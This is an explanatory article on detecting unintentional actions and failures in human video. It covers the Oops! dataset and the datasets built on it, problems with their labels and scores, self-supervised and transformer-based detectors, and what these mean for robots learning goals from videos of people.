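# Detecting unintentional actions and failures in human video as evidence of intent

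## What is an unintentional action, and why does it matter for learning goals from video?

An unintentional action is something a person does or causes without meaning to, such as dropping a cup, taking a wrong turning or falling on an icy step. Computer vision researchers train models to recognise these events in video and to find the moment an action starts to go wrong. This matters for robotics because many roboticists want machines to learn everyday tasks from videos of people, and those videos can include accidents.

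Suppose a short, silent video shows a man carrying a tray of dishes from a kitchen counter towards a table laid for dinner. He catches his foot on the edge of a rug and falls, and the dishes break. Anyone watching knows that he wanted the dishes on the table. A program that copies outcomes, treating the final state of a video as the person's goal, would store broken dishes on the floor as the goal. A robot that practised against that goal would score highest by breaking dishes. The images alone do not rule out this interpretation, because they show a man walking without hesitation from a counter with whole dishes to a floor with broken ones.

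### Action, outcome, goal and intention

An action is something a person does, as opposed to something that happens to them. Philosophers often start from Wittgenstein's question of what raising an arm involves beyond the arm moving upwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* contrasts raising an arm with a sleeper's arm moving when someone tickles them, which is an event but not something the sleeper did. An outcome is the state of the world that results from an action or an accident. A goal is an outcome that the person is trying to bring about, and an intention is the person's commitment to doing something, usually to achieve a goal.

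The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. The man with the tray shows all three. He planned earlier to serve dinner, he walks with the intention of reaching the table, and he walks intentionally. Extracting a goal from the clip means finding the second of these, the intention with which he walks.

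In ordinary English, we can truthfully say that someone is doing something even if they never finish it. "He is crossing the road" is true of a man even if a car hits him as he steps off the kerb. Likewise, "he is bringing the dishes to the table" is true of the clip up to the fall. The later frames don't make it false, and the last one shows only where the attempt stopped.

The philosopher Donald Davidson, following Elizabeth Anscombe, held that the same event can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action, which is intentional as flipping the switch and as turning on the light, but not as alerting the burglar. Likewise, the man with the tray puts his foot down on purpose, but does not mean to step on the edge of the rug. Whether an action is intentional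 therefore depends on how it is described, so any label that divides a video into intentional and unintentional stretches depends on a choice of description.

A person can also do something intentionally without having it as a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from Anscombe in which a man earns money by pumping water into a house's cistern, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. On this account, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor desired the harm. Competent everyday actions have harmless by-products of the same kind. Someone serving dinner knows that it will dirty plates, but dirtying them is not the goal. This limits how much accident detection can help a system learn goals from video, because removing every accident would still leave the foreseen by-products.

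### How actions go wrong

Psychologists who study human error classify it by cause. In the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason first asks whether the person intended to act. If not, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not class it as an error. He then asks whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the person made a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If the actions went as planned but did not bring about what the person wanted, the plan was probably at fault, and Reason calls this a mistake.

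Reason groups trips and fumbles with slips, as failures of execution, so the man with the tray made a slip because he carried out a sound plan wrongly. Suppose instead that he reaches the dining room and sets the tray down as he meant to, on a folding table too weak to hold it. The dishes still break, but now he has made a planning mistake. In passages from *A Life in Error* quoted in *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), Reason warns that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips. They can go unnoticed for long periods, and people may keep disagreeing about them afterwards because it is not always obvious what a good plan would have been.

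Or suppose that a dog runs between the man's legs. Reason's working definition of error covers planned activities that miss their goal "without the intervention of some chance agency". His example of what this excludes is a pedestrian struck down by falling space debris, who fails to cross the street but has made no error. The boundary is not sharp (a curled-up rug could count as bad luck or as carelessness), and computer vision researchers mostly ignore it. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) introduced a much-used collection of "fail" clips in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, and they include slips on ice and a bird that suddenly swoops in among the causes of unintentional action. Their term is therefore wider than Reason's "error", and a model that learns from such clips learns to detect trouble whatever its cause.

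Unlike these words, "failed attempt" describes any action that does not reach its goal, whatever the reason. The man's attempt to serve dinner fails in the rug, weak table and dog examples. A slip does not always make the attempt fail, because he may stumble, recover his balance and deliver every plate. Reason calls near misses of this kind "free lessons".

All these variants include a visible crash or wobble, which makes them easier to detect on video than the many slips that have neither. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and explained them with a model in which organised units of memory, called schemas, control familiar routines. The intention is the topmost schema. It activates subordinate schemas for the component movements, and each is triggered when the situation matches its conditions well enough.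 Norman traces slips to three kinds of fault: the person misjudges the situation or specifies the intention too loosely, the wrong schema becomes active (or the right one loses its activation), or an active schema is triggered at the wrong time or not at all. He excludes errors in choosing goals and making decisions, which roughly correspond to Reason's mistakes.

Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store along a route that is nearly the same as his route home. If the schema for the turn-off is not active enough when he reaches the junction, he follows the habitual route and arrives home without fish, having driven well the whole way. He also cites William James on absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. A video of this would show a person going to bed, smoothly and in the right order. It would show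 no onset of failure, because the error is a mismatch between the movements and the person's plan, which the camera does not record. Detectors that rely on visible disruption should therefore catch trips and spills far more readily than errors like these, and copying the outcome would be a mistake in both cases.

### Unintended and unsuccessful

The action in the tray clip is both unintended and unsuccessful, but an action can have either property without the other. In the table, success means success at the task the clip appears to show.

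| | The apparent task succeeds | The apparent task fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The result comes about as the person meant it to** | Intended success: the man carries the tray to the table and sets it down | Deliberate or pretended failure: an actor drops the tray on cue |
| **The result does not come about as the person meant it to** | Lucky success: the man trips, and the tray slides onto the table with every plate whole | Failed attempt: the man trips and the dishes break |

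Lucky success has long been a puzzle. In Reason's example, a golfer slices the ball, which bounces off a tree and onto the green. Reason declines to call this correct performance. In Davidson's example, a man tries to kill someone by shooting at him. The shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Did the man kill him intentionally? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply is that such an action is intentional only if it roughly follows the agent's plan, and the stampede was not part of this man's plan.

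When a golfer gets the ball onto the green by luck, a system that learns from video can still treat the clip as good evidence about the goal, because the golfer did want the ball there. The clip is useless as a lesson in how to play the shot. Throwing out every clip with an unintended event in it would therefore discard correct information about goals.

Deliberate failure causes the opposite problem. An actor who drops a tray on cue does what he intended, and he wants the dishes to break, at least as a means to a laugh. A system that classified the drop as an accident and inferred that his goal was to serve dinner would be wrong about the actor, though right about the character he plays. Staged accidents are also designed to look real.

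The table's columns sort clips by task success, and its rows sort them by intention. Sorting clips well by one does not guarantee sorting them well by the other. If nearly every training clip shows either an intended success or a failed attempt, we cannot tell from those clips which of the two a model has learned.

### From clips to rewards

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score for what it has done. Engineers have traditionally written the scoring rule by hand for each task. A rule for putting a bowl on a plate, for example, might combine the distance between the two with a condition that the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open. A reward model replaces such rules with a learned function that scores how well images or video satisfy a specification of the task. A reward learner is the system that builds a reward model from data, in this case videos of people. Liang,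 Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 methods for robots that draw on large pretrained models, and stress that these methods use the same name for scores that mean different things.

The two most important scores here are success and progress. A success detector returns only whether a task was completed, so its output for the tray clip should be "no" throughout. A progress reward rises as a task nears completion, so it should climb while the man approaches the table and drop sharply when the dishes break. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, explain that progress rewards are needed because a robot cannot tell from a final success score whether its current movement helps, changes nothing or undoes earlier work. Progress is also harder to learn than success, because the model must place the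 present moment within a longer task, and the same image can mean different amounts of progress depending on what came before.

Labels for progress are expensive, so many methods instead use the order of frames in successful demonstrations, assuming that later frames are closer to completion. Zhang and colleagues describe this assumption for demonstrations that succeed, where it is reasonable. In the tray clip, however, the same rule would give the broken dishes the highest score in the video. Checking whether a model gives later frames higher scores, which is a common test, would not catch this fault because, as Liang and colleagues point out, any score that merely rises with time will pass. Smaller errors may also be missed because learned rewards mostly capture overall progress and the likelihood of success. According to *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), they may fail to reflect subtle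 faults of execution.

How serious this is depends on where the goal comes from. If an engineer types "put the dishes on the table", the reward model has its goal, and the clip is an example of failure. Zhang and colleagues find that most progress reward models take their goals in language. Other methods take the goal from video. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) includes two examples. DVD learns to judge whether two videos show the same task and uses the similarity as a reward. XIRL rewards a robot for getting closer to a goal embedding, a list of numbers that represents the goal state. An embedding computed from the end of the tray clip would represent broken dishes. A written goal doesn't fully prevent the problem. If the accident clip is in the training data with the caption "man carries dishes to the table", a method that relies on frame order will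 associate those words with broken dishes.

Silent video alone does not show what a person intended, because a camera does not record goals. *Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020) gives the example of a person heating a wine bottle with a blowtorch. Viewers see the heating but infer that the purpose is to open the bottle. Spoken commentary, such as "oh no, the plates!", would often help, but much footage has none.

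People usually manage what they set out to do, so the last frame of a video usually shows the outcome they wanted. A few accidents among many successes may therefore do little harm to a reward learner that copies outcomes. Epstein and colleagues observe that standard action datasets lean towards successful outcomes because people usually succeed. They consider this bias a defect, since a model cannot learn to recognise failure from data without failures, but it helps a learner that copies outcomes. Accidents are a more serious problem in tasks at which people fail more often than they succeed, such as a difficult skateboard trick, and in footage that someone posted because it went wrong.

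The proposal to use accident detectors in reward learning assumes that models can recognise that something unintended happened and find when it began, that they can infer from the accident what the person was trying to do, and that rewards learned with this information are better than rewards learned without it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A detector could mark the exact frame in which the man's foot catches the rug without providing any information about where he was taking the dishes. A model could name the table as their destination, and the learned reward might still be no better, because accidents were too rare in the training data to have distorted it or because a written instruction had already supplied the goal.

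## What do datasets of accidents contain, and what do their labels mean?

Several video datasets of accidents draw on Oops!, a collection of "fail" clips that Epstein and colleagues assembled from YouTube. Other researchers have added written goals, activity classes and timed descriptions to the same clips. Faults in the original collection therefore carry over into the later datasets, and a detector trained on any of them learns the original annotators' idea of "unintentional".

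### From fail compilations to labelled clips

Epstein and colleagues built Oops! from fail compilations, which are videos that string together short amateur recordings of mishaps. They downloaded the compilations from channels that gather recordings from many uploaders. File names in a later dataset built from Oops!, available on Hugging Face, include "25 Best Trampoline Fail Nominees" and "26 Bad Friend Nominees", both from FailArmy's "Hall of Fame" series. Editors pick clips like these because they are entertaining, so the collection is a poor guide to how people usually fail.

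Epstein and colleagues used scene-detection software to split each compilation into clips. They discarded clips under 3 seconds, which were unlikely to show a complete scene, and clips over 30 seconds, which probably contained several scenes because the software had missed a cut. The remaining clips have a median length of 7.6 seconds.

The software also missed cuts in shorter clips. Zatsarynna, Abu Farha and Gall (2022), in *Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction*, report that many clips in both the training and test sets contain several unrelated scenes. The accident may happen in one scene while the others show different people doing something else. They left these clips out of the first stage of training but kept them in the tests to compare their results with earlier ones.

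Epstein and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label the clips. Each worker needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. Three workers watched each clip, marked the moment "when failure starts to happen", and said whether the clip contained any unintentional action. Epstein and colleagues equate the marked moment with the point when actions start to become unintentional. They removed a clip if most workers saw no failure in it, or if the failure came at the very beginning or end, which suggested a bad cut. They also labelled a small set of clips themselves and used it to catch careless work.

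In their paper on the Oops! dataset, Epstein and colleagues report 20,338 clips, but on the project's web page they report 20,723. Zatsarynna and colleagues also give 20,723 in their description of the released files.

| | Paper (2019) | Release as described in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | 20,338 | 20,723 |
| Labelled training clips | 7,368 | 6,065 |
| Labelled test clips | 6,739 | 4,711 |

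The release has 385 more clips but 3,331 fewer labelled ones, so it does more than add clips to the original collection. Neither the project page nor the 2022 paper explains the change. Cutting the compilations again and filtering the labels more strictly could produce this pattern, but that is a guess. Two papers that report results on "the Oops! test set" may therefore have used different clips.

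The filtering may also be incomplete. *Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang, 2022) applied much the same checks to the labelled clips and kept about 7,800. Both versions in the table have well over 10,000 labelled clips, which suggests that the files still included many that should have failed the original checks.

### How one mark labels a whole clip

A worker marks only a time, and software derives the other labels from it. A one-second window that ends before the marked time is labeled intentional, a window that contains it is transitional, and any later window is unintentional. For the man who trips while carrying a tray of dishes, everything after the trip would be labeled "unintentional", even when he sits up and deliberately starts collecting the pieces. The "intentional" label on his walk across the kitchen would mean only that he had not yet tripped.

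The instruction to the workers also equates failing with acting unintentionally, which works for a trip but not for a planning mistake. If the man sets the tray down on a table too weak to hold it, the visible failure starts when the table gives way, but his mistake was choosing that table. Epstein and colleagues state that Oops! includes errors of both planning and execution, but they sorted only 270 clips by cause, into nine types. The labels on the remaining clips do not distinguish between slips, planning mistakes and bad luck.

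Marks can also be ambiguous when a clip shows several people. In one example from the paper, two children play a competitive game that one of them must lose. The winner intended the loser to fail, but the clip's single mark does not identify whose intention it refers to.

### How closely annotators agree

The three workers usually placed their marks close together, with a median standard deviation of about half a second, or 6.6% of the clip's length. Epstein and colleagues also collected a fourth mark for the test clips and compared it with the first three. It fell within one second in 88.0% of cases and within a quarter of a second in 62.1%.

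These percentages depend on a lenient scoring rule that counts the fourth mark as correct if it is close to any of the other three. Epstein and colleagues chose this rule because one accident often leads to another. In one clip, a car hits another car and then a pedestrian. In a second, a person falls into a fountain and falls again while climbing out. In each clip, either moment is a reasonable choice for when things went wrong.

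*UAL-Bench* (Abdullah, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter rule to 1,589 of the clips. It compared the fourth worker's mark with only the earliest of the other three, and agreement fell to 72.5% within one second and 25.17% within a quarter of a second. Suppose three workers marked a clip at 3.0, 3.4 and 4.1 seconds, and the fourth marked it at 4.2. The fourth mark is correct at both limits under the original rule, because it is 0.1 seconds from the nearest mark, but wrong at both under the stricter rule, because it is 1.2 seconds from the earliest. The two studies used different selections of clips, so the rule may not account for the whole drop, but both studies' figures for human agreement depend on how the marks were scored. *UAL-Bench* lists its human figure beside a model score from the original paper, which used the lenient rule. The model therefore appears to beat people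 at the quarter-second limit, but the comparison is unfair because the two scores follow different rules.

The one-second limit is generous for such short clips. A window of one second on either side of a mark covers about a quarter of a clip of median length, and random guessing succeeds 25.9% of the time. Onsets also cluster near the middle of clips, so guessing the same point in every clip succeeds 53.1% of the time. The fourth worker's 88.0% is far better than either, but the appropriate baseline is 53.1%.

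How much this imprecision matters depends on how the labels are used. At an ordinary walking pace, the man with the tray covers more than half a metre in half a second, so a reward learner that needs the exact frame in which his foot catches the rug cannot rely on these labels. If the learner only has to discard the accident, it can cut the clip a second early and lose little.

### Written goals

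A time mark doesn't record the goal, so Epstein and Vondrick asked Mechanical Turk workers two questions about a subset of the clips: "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" They collected answers for 4,675 training clips and 3,404 test clips.

They then used language software to reduce each answer to a subject, a verb and an object, such as "athlete wins game" for a goal or "man spills groceries" for a failure. Many workers wrote that someone "tries to" do something, so the researchers corrected these sentences by hand to make the attempted action the verb. The resulting vocabulary has 3,615 entries.

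Shortening the sentences to subject-verb-object triples drops information that a robot would need. For example, "The man is carrying the dishes to the table" becomes "man carries dishes", which omits the destination. A reward learner would do better to use the full sentences, which may include it.

The first question also assumes that each clip has one goal. *Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, 2021), the master's thesis behind the 2022 paper of the same name, gives the example of a basketball player who runs towards the basket to shoot, then slips and falls. His ultimate aim is to help his team win. "Reach the basket", "score" and "win the game" would all be correct answers, but they would give a robot three different things to practise. The annotators' instructions do not specify which level of goal to give.

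### Separate classes for the intended and the unintended

Chakravarthy and colleagues turned the written answers into a fixed set of classes. Their dataset, W-Oops, has 1,582 training clips and 526 test clips. Each clip has one label for the goal-directed activity, such as "hit ball", and another for the unintentional activity, such as "fall ground".

There are 44 goal-directed classes. The 2022 paper and the thesis's chapter on the dataset both give 30 unintentional classes. A chart in the thesis also names 30, and a calculation elsewhere in it uses that number. The thesis's abstract gives 33, which is almost certainly a mistake or a figure left over from an earlier version.

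The researchers reached these numbers by extracting verb-noun pairs from the written answers and editing them by hand. They dropped pairs that made no clear sense, such as "fly bike", and merged others, so that jumping over a fence and jumping over a chair both became "jump over obstacle". They then checked every clip's label and removed any class with fewer than 15 clips. During this check, the annotator could discard a clip if the person's goal was ambiguous, so W-Oops makes goals look easier to read from video than they are.

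Most of the goal-directed classes also name activities, such as "walking", "running", "skateboard" and "filming", rather than the outcomes the person wanted. Sports and stunts dominate the list, and few classes resemble household work ("catch object" and "dump fluid" come closest). Even a model that classified every W-Oops clip correctly could therefore be of little help to a robot learning to lay a table.

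Chakravarthy and colleagues also measured how well the intended activity predicts the accident. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which would be 0 bits if the activity fully determined the accident and about 4.91 bits if all 30 accidents were equally likely whatever the activity. The measured values lie in between, so the activity gives some information about the accident (cycling accidents tend to be falls, for example) but does not fully determine it. A model can therefore partly predict one label from the other without understanding the accident.

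### Timed descriptions

UAL-Bench combines written descriptions with times. Abdullah and colleagues took clips from the Oops! validation set, excluded those with multiple scenes, and joined each clip's description of the intention to its description of what went wrong. The resulting set has 1,589 clips, with descriptions that average 92 words. They also prepared 3,778 clips from the Oops! training set in a question-and-answer format for training models.

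Each description comes with a start and an end time. The start is the earliest of the three original marks. Because Oops! has no end times, the researchers assumed that the unusual event lasts until the end of the clip, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This assumption has a large effect on the usual score for such a task, which divides the overlap between the predicted and labelled stretches by the total time they cover together. A program that always answers "the whole clip" gets a score equal to the labelled share of the clip, which is at least 0.5 for 64.88% of the clips. Abdullah and colleagues found that this answer beat their best models, and they proposed a different measure based on the distance in seconds between predicted and labelled times.

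The UAL-Bench test gives a model a description and requires it to find the matching stretch of video. The description already includes the accident and the goal, so the model does not have to detect the accident or infer the goal.

"Unusual" is also a wider category than "unintentional". Besides the Oops! clips, the benchmark includes 172 humorous clips and a set of videos of autistic children flapping their arms, banging their heads or spinning. These movements are not accidents, so detecting them is not evidence that a model can recognise unintended action.

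### Failures made to order

Goyal and colleagues introduced the first version of Something-Something in *The "Something Something" Video Database* (2017). Crowd workers received a short caption with gaps, such as "Putting something into something", chose objects to fill the gaps and filmed themselves acting it out. The second version, Something-Something V2, has 220,847 clips in 174 classes.

Some of these classes describe failure, such as "Trying but failing to attach something to something because it doesn't stick" and "Trying to pour something into something, but missing so it spills next to it". Others describe pretending, such as "Pretending to put something into something". Two classes include both pretended and failed actions: "Pretending or failing to wipe something off of something" and "Pretending or trying and failing to twist something".

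A model cannot learn from the labels in those two classes to tell a failed attempt from a pretence. Combining the two is understandable, because a hand that twists a rigid object without effect looks much the same in either case. But only the failed attempt is evidence that the person wanted a clean surface.

The failures in the other classes are not accidents either, because the workers were told to miss the glass and spill the water. The dataset has an advantage over Oops! because its captions record what the person filming had agreed to do. It is useful for learning what failed pouring looks like, but it contains little evidence about how people behave when they are trying to fill the glass.

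### An onlooker's judgment

The labels in the Oops! dataset record what annotators concluded from a few seconds of footage. Nobody asked the people in the clips what they had meant to do, so agreement between annotators shows only that a clip looks like an accident to most people. That is usually enough to identify an accident, since people rarely do things like fall off a trampoline on purpose. Labels are more likely to be wrong for pranks, risky stunts and rough play, where the same movement could be deliberate or accidental.

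Playback speed can change how intentional an action seems. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed participants either surveillance footage of a killing or broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. Participants who watched in slow motion judged the action to be more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because the person seemed to have had more time to act. This happened even when participants knew how much time had really passed. Showing participants both versions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

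*The Impact of Video Speed on the Decision-Making Process of Sports Officials* (Spitz et al., 2018) compared elite football referees' assessments of fouls shown at normal speed and in slow motion. The referees were about equally accurate at deciding whether a foul had occurred, but chose more severe punishments after slow motion. This supports the idea that video speed alters judgments of blame, although the study did not test perceived intent directly.

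Epstein and colleagues cite the 2016 finding as one reason to train models on playback speed, noting that sitting down slowly looks deliberate while dropping suddenly into a seat looks accidental. The finding is also a reason for caution about their labels, because compilation editors sometimes replay a fall in slow motion, and a worker who sees only the replay may judge it differently from one who sees the fall at normal speed.

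People may also be biased towards seeing acts as intentional. In *It's No Accident*, Rosset (2008) gave participants sentences about acts that someone could do on purpose or by accident, such as "He set the house on fire". Participants who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts to be intentional. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and need further thought to judge an act accidental. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) reported evidence against this bias. The size of any effect on the Oops! labels is unknown, because Oops! workers watched videos, while Rosset's participants read sentences.

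The labelling task influences workers in the opposite direction. They have good reason to expect a failure, because they are asked to mark when one starts and the clips come from compilations of failures. This expectation could lead them to classify a deliberate act as an accident, or to mark an onset in a clip where nothing unintended happened. Nobody has measured either influence on these clips, so we cannot tell which way the labels err overall.

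### Staged accidents and missing recoveries

Fail videos attract viewers, which gives people a reason to stage them. Epstein and colleagues report no check for staging in Oops!, and their filters would not reliably remove staged clips. Workers could reject a clip if they saw no unintentional action, but the more convincing the acting, the more likely they were to keep it. The share of staged clips in the dataset is unknown.

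A well-acted fall may be an acceptable training example for a detector that only has to recognise what accidents look like, but it is misleading for a system that infers goals, because the goal in the label will be the character's and not the actor's. Staged clips could also teach a detector comic conventions that are less common in real accidents, such as a long confident approach followed by a spectacular crash.

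Clips in which something goes wrong but the person still succeeds are largely missing. An editor looking for fails has little use for a clip of a man who trips but still delivers every plate. If such a clip did reach the workers, they might report that it contained no failure, and the filter would then remove it. Chakravarthy and colleagues include failure in their description of the problem, writing that people in videos of unintentional action do not achieve their goals. Near misses do appear in Something-Something V2, which has a class called "Pushing something so that it almost falls off but doesn't", but the workers perform them on purpose.

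Filling this gap would take footage of people who stumble and recover, ideally with a record of what each person intended to do before filming began. Adding videos of ordinary successes would not be enough. Zatsarynna and colleagues mention one group that gathered extra videos of purely intentional action, but such videos don't show an unintended event followed by success.

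## How does a trained detector find the moment an action goes wrong?

Most detectors of unintentional action cut a clip into short overlapping windows, score each window for signs that something is starting to go wrong, and return the time of the highest score. Epstein and colleagues built the first detector of this kind for the Oops! dataset. Later researchers kept the same basic method but changed how the network learns to describe a window, how much of the rest of the clip it uses, and how it learns from annotators who disagree.

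### One clip through the basic detector

Suppose the clip of the man with the tray lasts 8 seconds and he catches his foot on the rug at 5.1 seconds. Epstein and colleagues cut clips into one-second windows that start a quarter of a second apart, which gives 29 windows for this clip. Each window has 16 frames, which pass through ResNet3D-18, an 18-layer neural network whose filters span neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels, so it can respond to motion. The network turns each window into 512 numbers, called features, and a small classifier converts these into a score for each of three classes: intentional, transitional and unintentional.

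Under the labelling rule for Oops!, the 17 windows that end before the trip are intentional, the 4 that contain it are transitional, and the 8 that start after it are unintentional. The detector runs without these labels. It compares the transitional scores of all 29 windows and takes the centre of the highest-scoring window as the onset of failure. If that window runs from 4.5 to 5.5 seconds, the predicted onset is 5.0 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds early.

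Because this rule picks a maximum, the detector returns an onset for every clip, even clips where nothing goes wrong. A system that must first decide whether an accident happened needs an extra step, such as a minimum score.

Researchers train the detector in two ways. They can freeze the video network's weights and use the labelled clips to train only a linear classifier, which adds up the network's features with learned weights. This shows how useful the features already are. Alternatively, they can fine-tune the network by adjusting its weights on the labelled clips as well, which shows how well the whole system can do. The strongest detector in the 2020 comparison used a network that had already learned to name actions from Kinetics, a collection of more than 600,000 labelled videos.

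### Three tasks and their scores

Classification accuracy is the share of windows the detector classifies correctly. Most windows lie clearly before or after the onset. Duka, Kukleva and Schiele (2022), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Training for Unintentional Action Recognition*, counted 18,069 intentional, 4,137 transitional and 19,679 unintentional windows in their sample of the Oops! dataset. If every window counts equally, a detector could score 90% by classifying every other window correctly and missing every transition.

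Localization accuracy is the share of clips in which the predicted onset falls within a set limit, either 1 second or a quarter of a second, of any annotator's mark. It depends only on how the detector ranks the windows by transitional score. The centre of any window that contains the mark is within half a second of it, so any of the four transitional windows in the tray clip meets the one-second limit. Only two of them meet the quarter-second limit. All four have the same training label, so the classifier isn't trained to prefer the two central ones. A detector that always picked one of the transitional windows at random would be within a quarter of a second of the mark about half the time.

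In the anticipation task, the detector receives one window and must predict the class of the window 1.5 seconds later. In the tray clip, 23 windows have another window that far ahead. For 11 of them, the right answer is "intentional". Another 6 already contain the trip or come after it, so the detector only has to recognise that an accident is under way. Only the remaining 6, which show the man walking normally shortly before his accident, require the detector to predict an accident that has not yet started, so a high anticipation score is weak evidence of foresight.

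The published anticipation scores are also hard to compare. Epstein and colleagues report 59.7% for the Kinetics network and 56.7% for their best self-supervised one, and put chance at 50% although the task has three classes. Zatsarynna and colleagues could not reproduce these results, obtaining 67.6% and 61.5% when they evaluated the same two networks. Duka and colleagues later reached 78.1%, which is 21.4 points above the published self-supervised score but only 16.6 above the reproduced one.

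### Learning from video without onset labels

Marking onsets by hand is slow. Epstein and colleagues deliberately kept the labelled training set small to test self-supervised learning, in which a network is first trained on a task whose answers come from the video itself. They compared three such tasks.

The first is guessing playback speed. The researchers sample 16 frames from a video at 4, 8, 16 or 30 frames per second, so that the same number of frames covers anything from 4 seconds to about half a second. The network must say which rate they used. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy:

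loss = −log(probability that the network gives to the true rate)

The loss is 0.36 when the network gives the true rate a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 when it gives it 0.1. A single frame does not reveal the rate, so the network has to represent motion. It also has to represent how long ordinary events take, since a walk looks sped up only by comparison with normal walking.

In the second task, the network predicts the middle of a sequence from its surroundings. The idea is that accidents depart from what the surrounding video would lead one to expect. A small additional network takes the features of an earlier clip and a later one and produces a guess at the features of the clip between them. Training compares this guess with the real middle clip and with clips from other videos, using the score z (the product of the two feature lists, scaled by their length), and maximises

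log( e^z(middle) / (e^z(middle) + sum of e^z(other clips)) )

This fraction approaches 1 when the guess resembles the real middle clip much more than it resembles the others.

The third task is to recover the order of three shuffled clips with half-second gaps between them. The network chooses among the six possible orders and is again trained with a cross-entropy loss.

Of the three pretraining tasks, predicting video speed worked best. With a frozen network, it gave 53.4% classification accuracy, almost the same as the 53.6% from Kinetics features, which required hundreds of thousands of human labels. Using only a tenth of the onset labels reduced its accuracy to 49.9%. Predicting the middle clip gave 50.0% and restoring clip order gave 49.8%, compared with 48.2% without pretraining. In localization within one second, restoring clip order scored 43.3%, which was worse than the 47.8% without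 pretraining.

Zatsarynna and colleagues traced the weak results to the short stretch of video that these tasks use. In their example, a skater jumps, loses his balance and falls. Each window looks much like the next, and the change is obvious only between windows that are further apart. They therefore drew training examples from the whole clip and combined two losses.

One is a contrastive loss, which gives similar features to some pairs of windows and different features to others:

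loss = −log( q(x, y) / (q(x, y) + sum of q(x, n)) )

Here x and y are neighbouring windows, each n is a window from at least three steps away in its own clip, and q grows with the similarity of the two windows' features. The distant windows come from every clip in the training batch. Training on the tray clip would make the features of two neighbouring moments of walking more similar, and those of the walk and the fall less similar. It would also separate the features of the first and last steps of the walk, although both are intentional. Zatsarynna and colleagues accept this drawback because distant windows are more likely than neighbouring ones to have different labels.

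The other loss trains the network to predict which of two windows from the same clip came first, based on their features. This task is easier than sorting three clips. With examples from the whole clip, learning order in pairs gave 60.0% classification accuracy, compared with 47.2% for learning to sort three clips. Together, the two new losses reached 60.9% in classification and 70.5% and 41.3% in localization. All three scores are higher than those of the frozen Kinetics network.

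The order loss may succeed without the network representing anything about intention. Every usable Oops! clip runs from intended action to accident, so "later in the clip" is nearly the same as "unintentional", and a network that learns which of two windows comes later has already learned part of the answer. Zatsarynna and colleagues acknowledge that fail compilations are biased in their actions, scenes and the timing of the accident. The advantage of the order loss also nearly disappears with fine-tuning, where their network scored 61.9%, against 61.6% for playback speed and 64.0% for Kinetics.

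Duka and colleagues chose practice tasks that imitate accidents more directly. They reasoned that accidents often involve a sudden change in the speed or direction of motion, so they edited videos to produce such changes and trained a network to name the edit. The eight possible answers are an unedited sequence, three uniform speed-ups (by factors of 2, 4 and 8), a speed-up that starts at a random point, a sequence played forwards and then backwards, a shuffled sequence, and a sequence with frames left out at random. The speed-up from a random point was the most useful single edit. It resembles the tray clip, in which a steady walk suddenly turns into fast movement.

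Duka and colleagues train their model in three stages. In the first, they rearrange frames inside a short clip. In the second, they rearrange whole clips within the video but keep the frames inside each clip in order. The third stage uses human labels that mark when the action starts to go wrong. When they skipped the first two stages and trained only on the labels, classification accuracy fell by 4.5 to 4.8 points across the four versions they tested.

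### Using the rest of the clip

A one-second window of a man on the floor among broken dishes does not show how he got there. Someone who had seen him walking a moment earlier would conclude that he fell. The basic detector scores each window separately, so it cannot use the earlier footage.

Epstein and Vondrick used a transformer, a type of network that updates the description of each item in a sequence with information from all the others. A 3D network like the one in the basic detector first describes each one-second window. The transformer then compares all the windows with each other and gives more weight to the relevant ones, so the features of the man on the floor can include information about the walk. A final layer assigns each window to one of the three classes.

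They trained this model from scratch with two losses. The first is a cross-entropy loss on the onset labels, which counts errors on rare classes more heavily so that the more common windows do not outweigh the few transitional ones. The second trains the model to detect whether a sequence is intact. For this loss, the researchers sometimes split a video in two and either swapped the halves or replaced one with a piece of another video. They added the second loss to the first at half weight.

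The model classified 77.9% of windows correctly. Its localization accuracy was 72.4% within one second and 39.9% within a quarter of a second. Epstein and Vondrick also tested a 3D network trained on the same kind of onset labels but without a transformer. They averaged its predictions over neighbouring windows so that it drew on the same length of video, and it scored 59.4%, 68.7% and 39.8% on these three measures. Adding the transformer therefore raised classification accuracy by 18.5 points and localization accuracy within a quarter of a second by 0.1 points.

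The same pattern appears in two other groups' experiments. Duka and colleagues compared a version of their model that handles each short clip separately with one that also relates the clips to one another. With their stronger image network, relating the clips raised classification from 65.5% to 76.9%, but localization rose only from 72.2% to 72.8% within one second and from 41.4% to 42.8% within a quarter of a second. Zatsarynna and colleagues compared drawing training examples from nearby parts of a clip with drawing them from the whole clip. Wider sampling raised classification from 57.2% to 60.9%, while localization within one second went from 70.7% to 70.5%.

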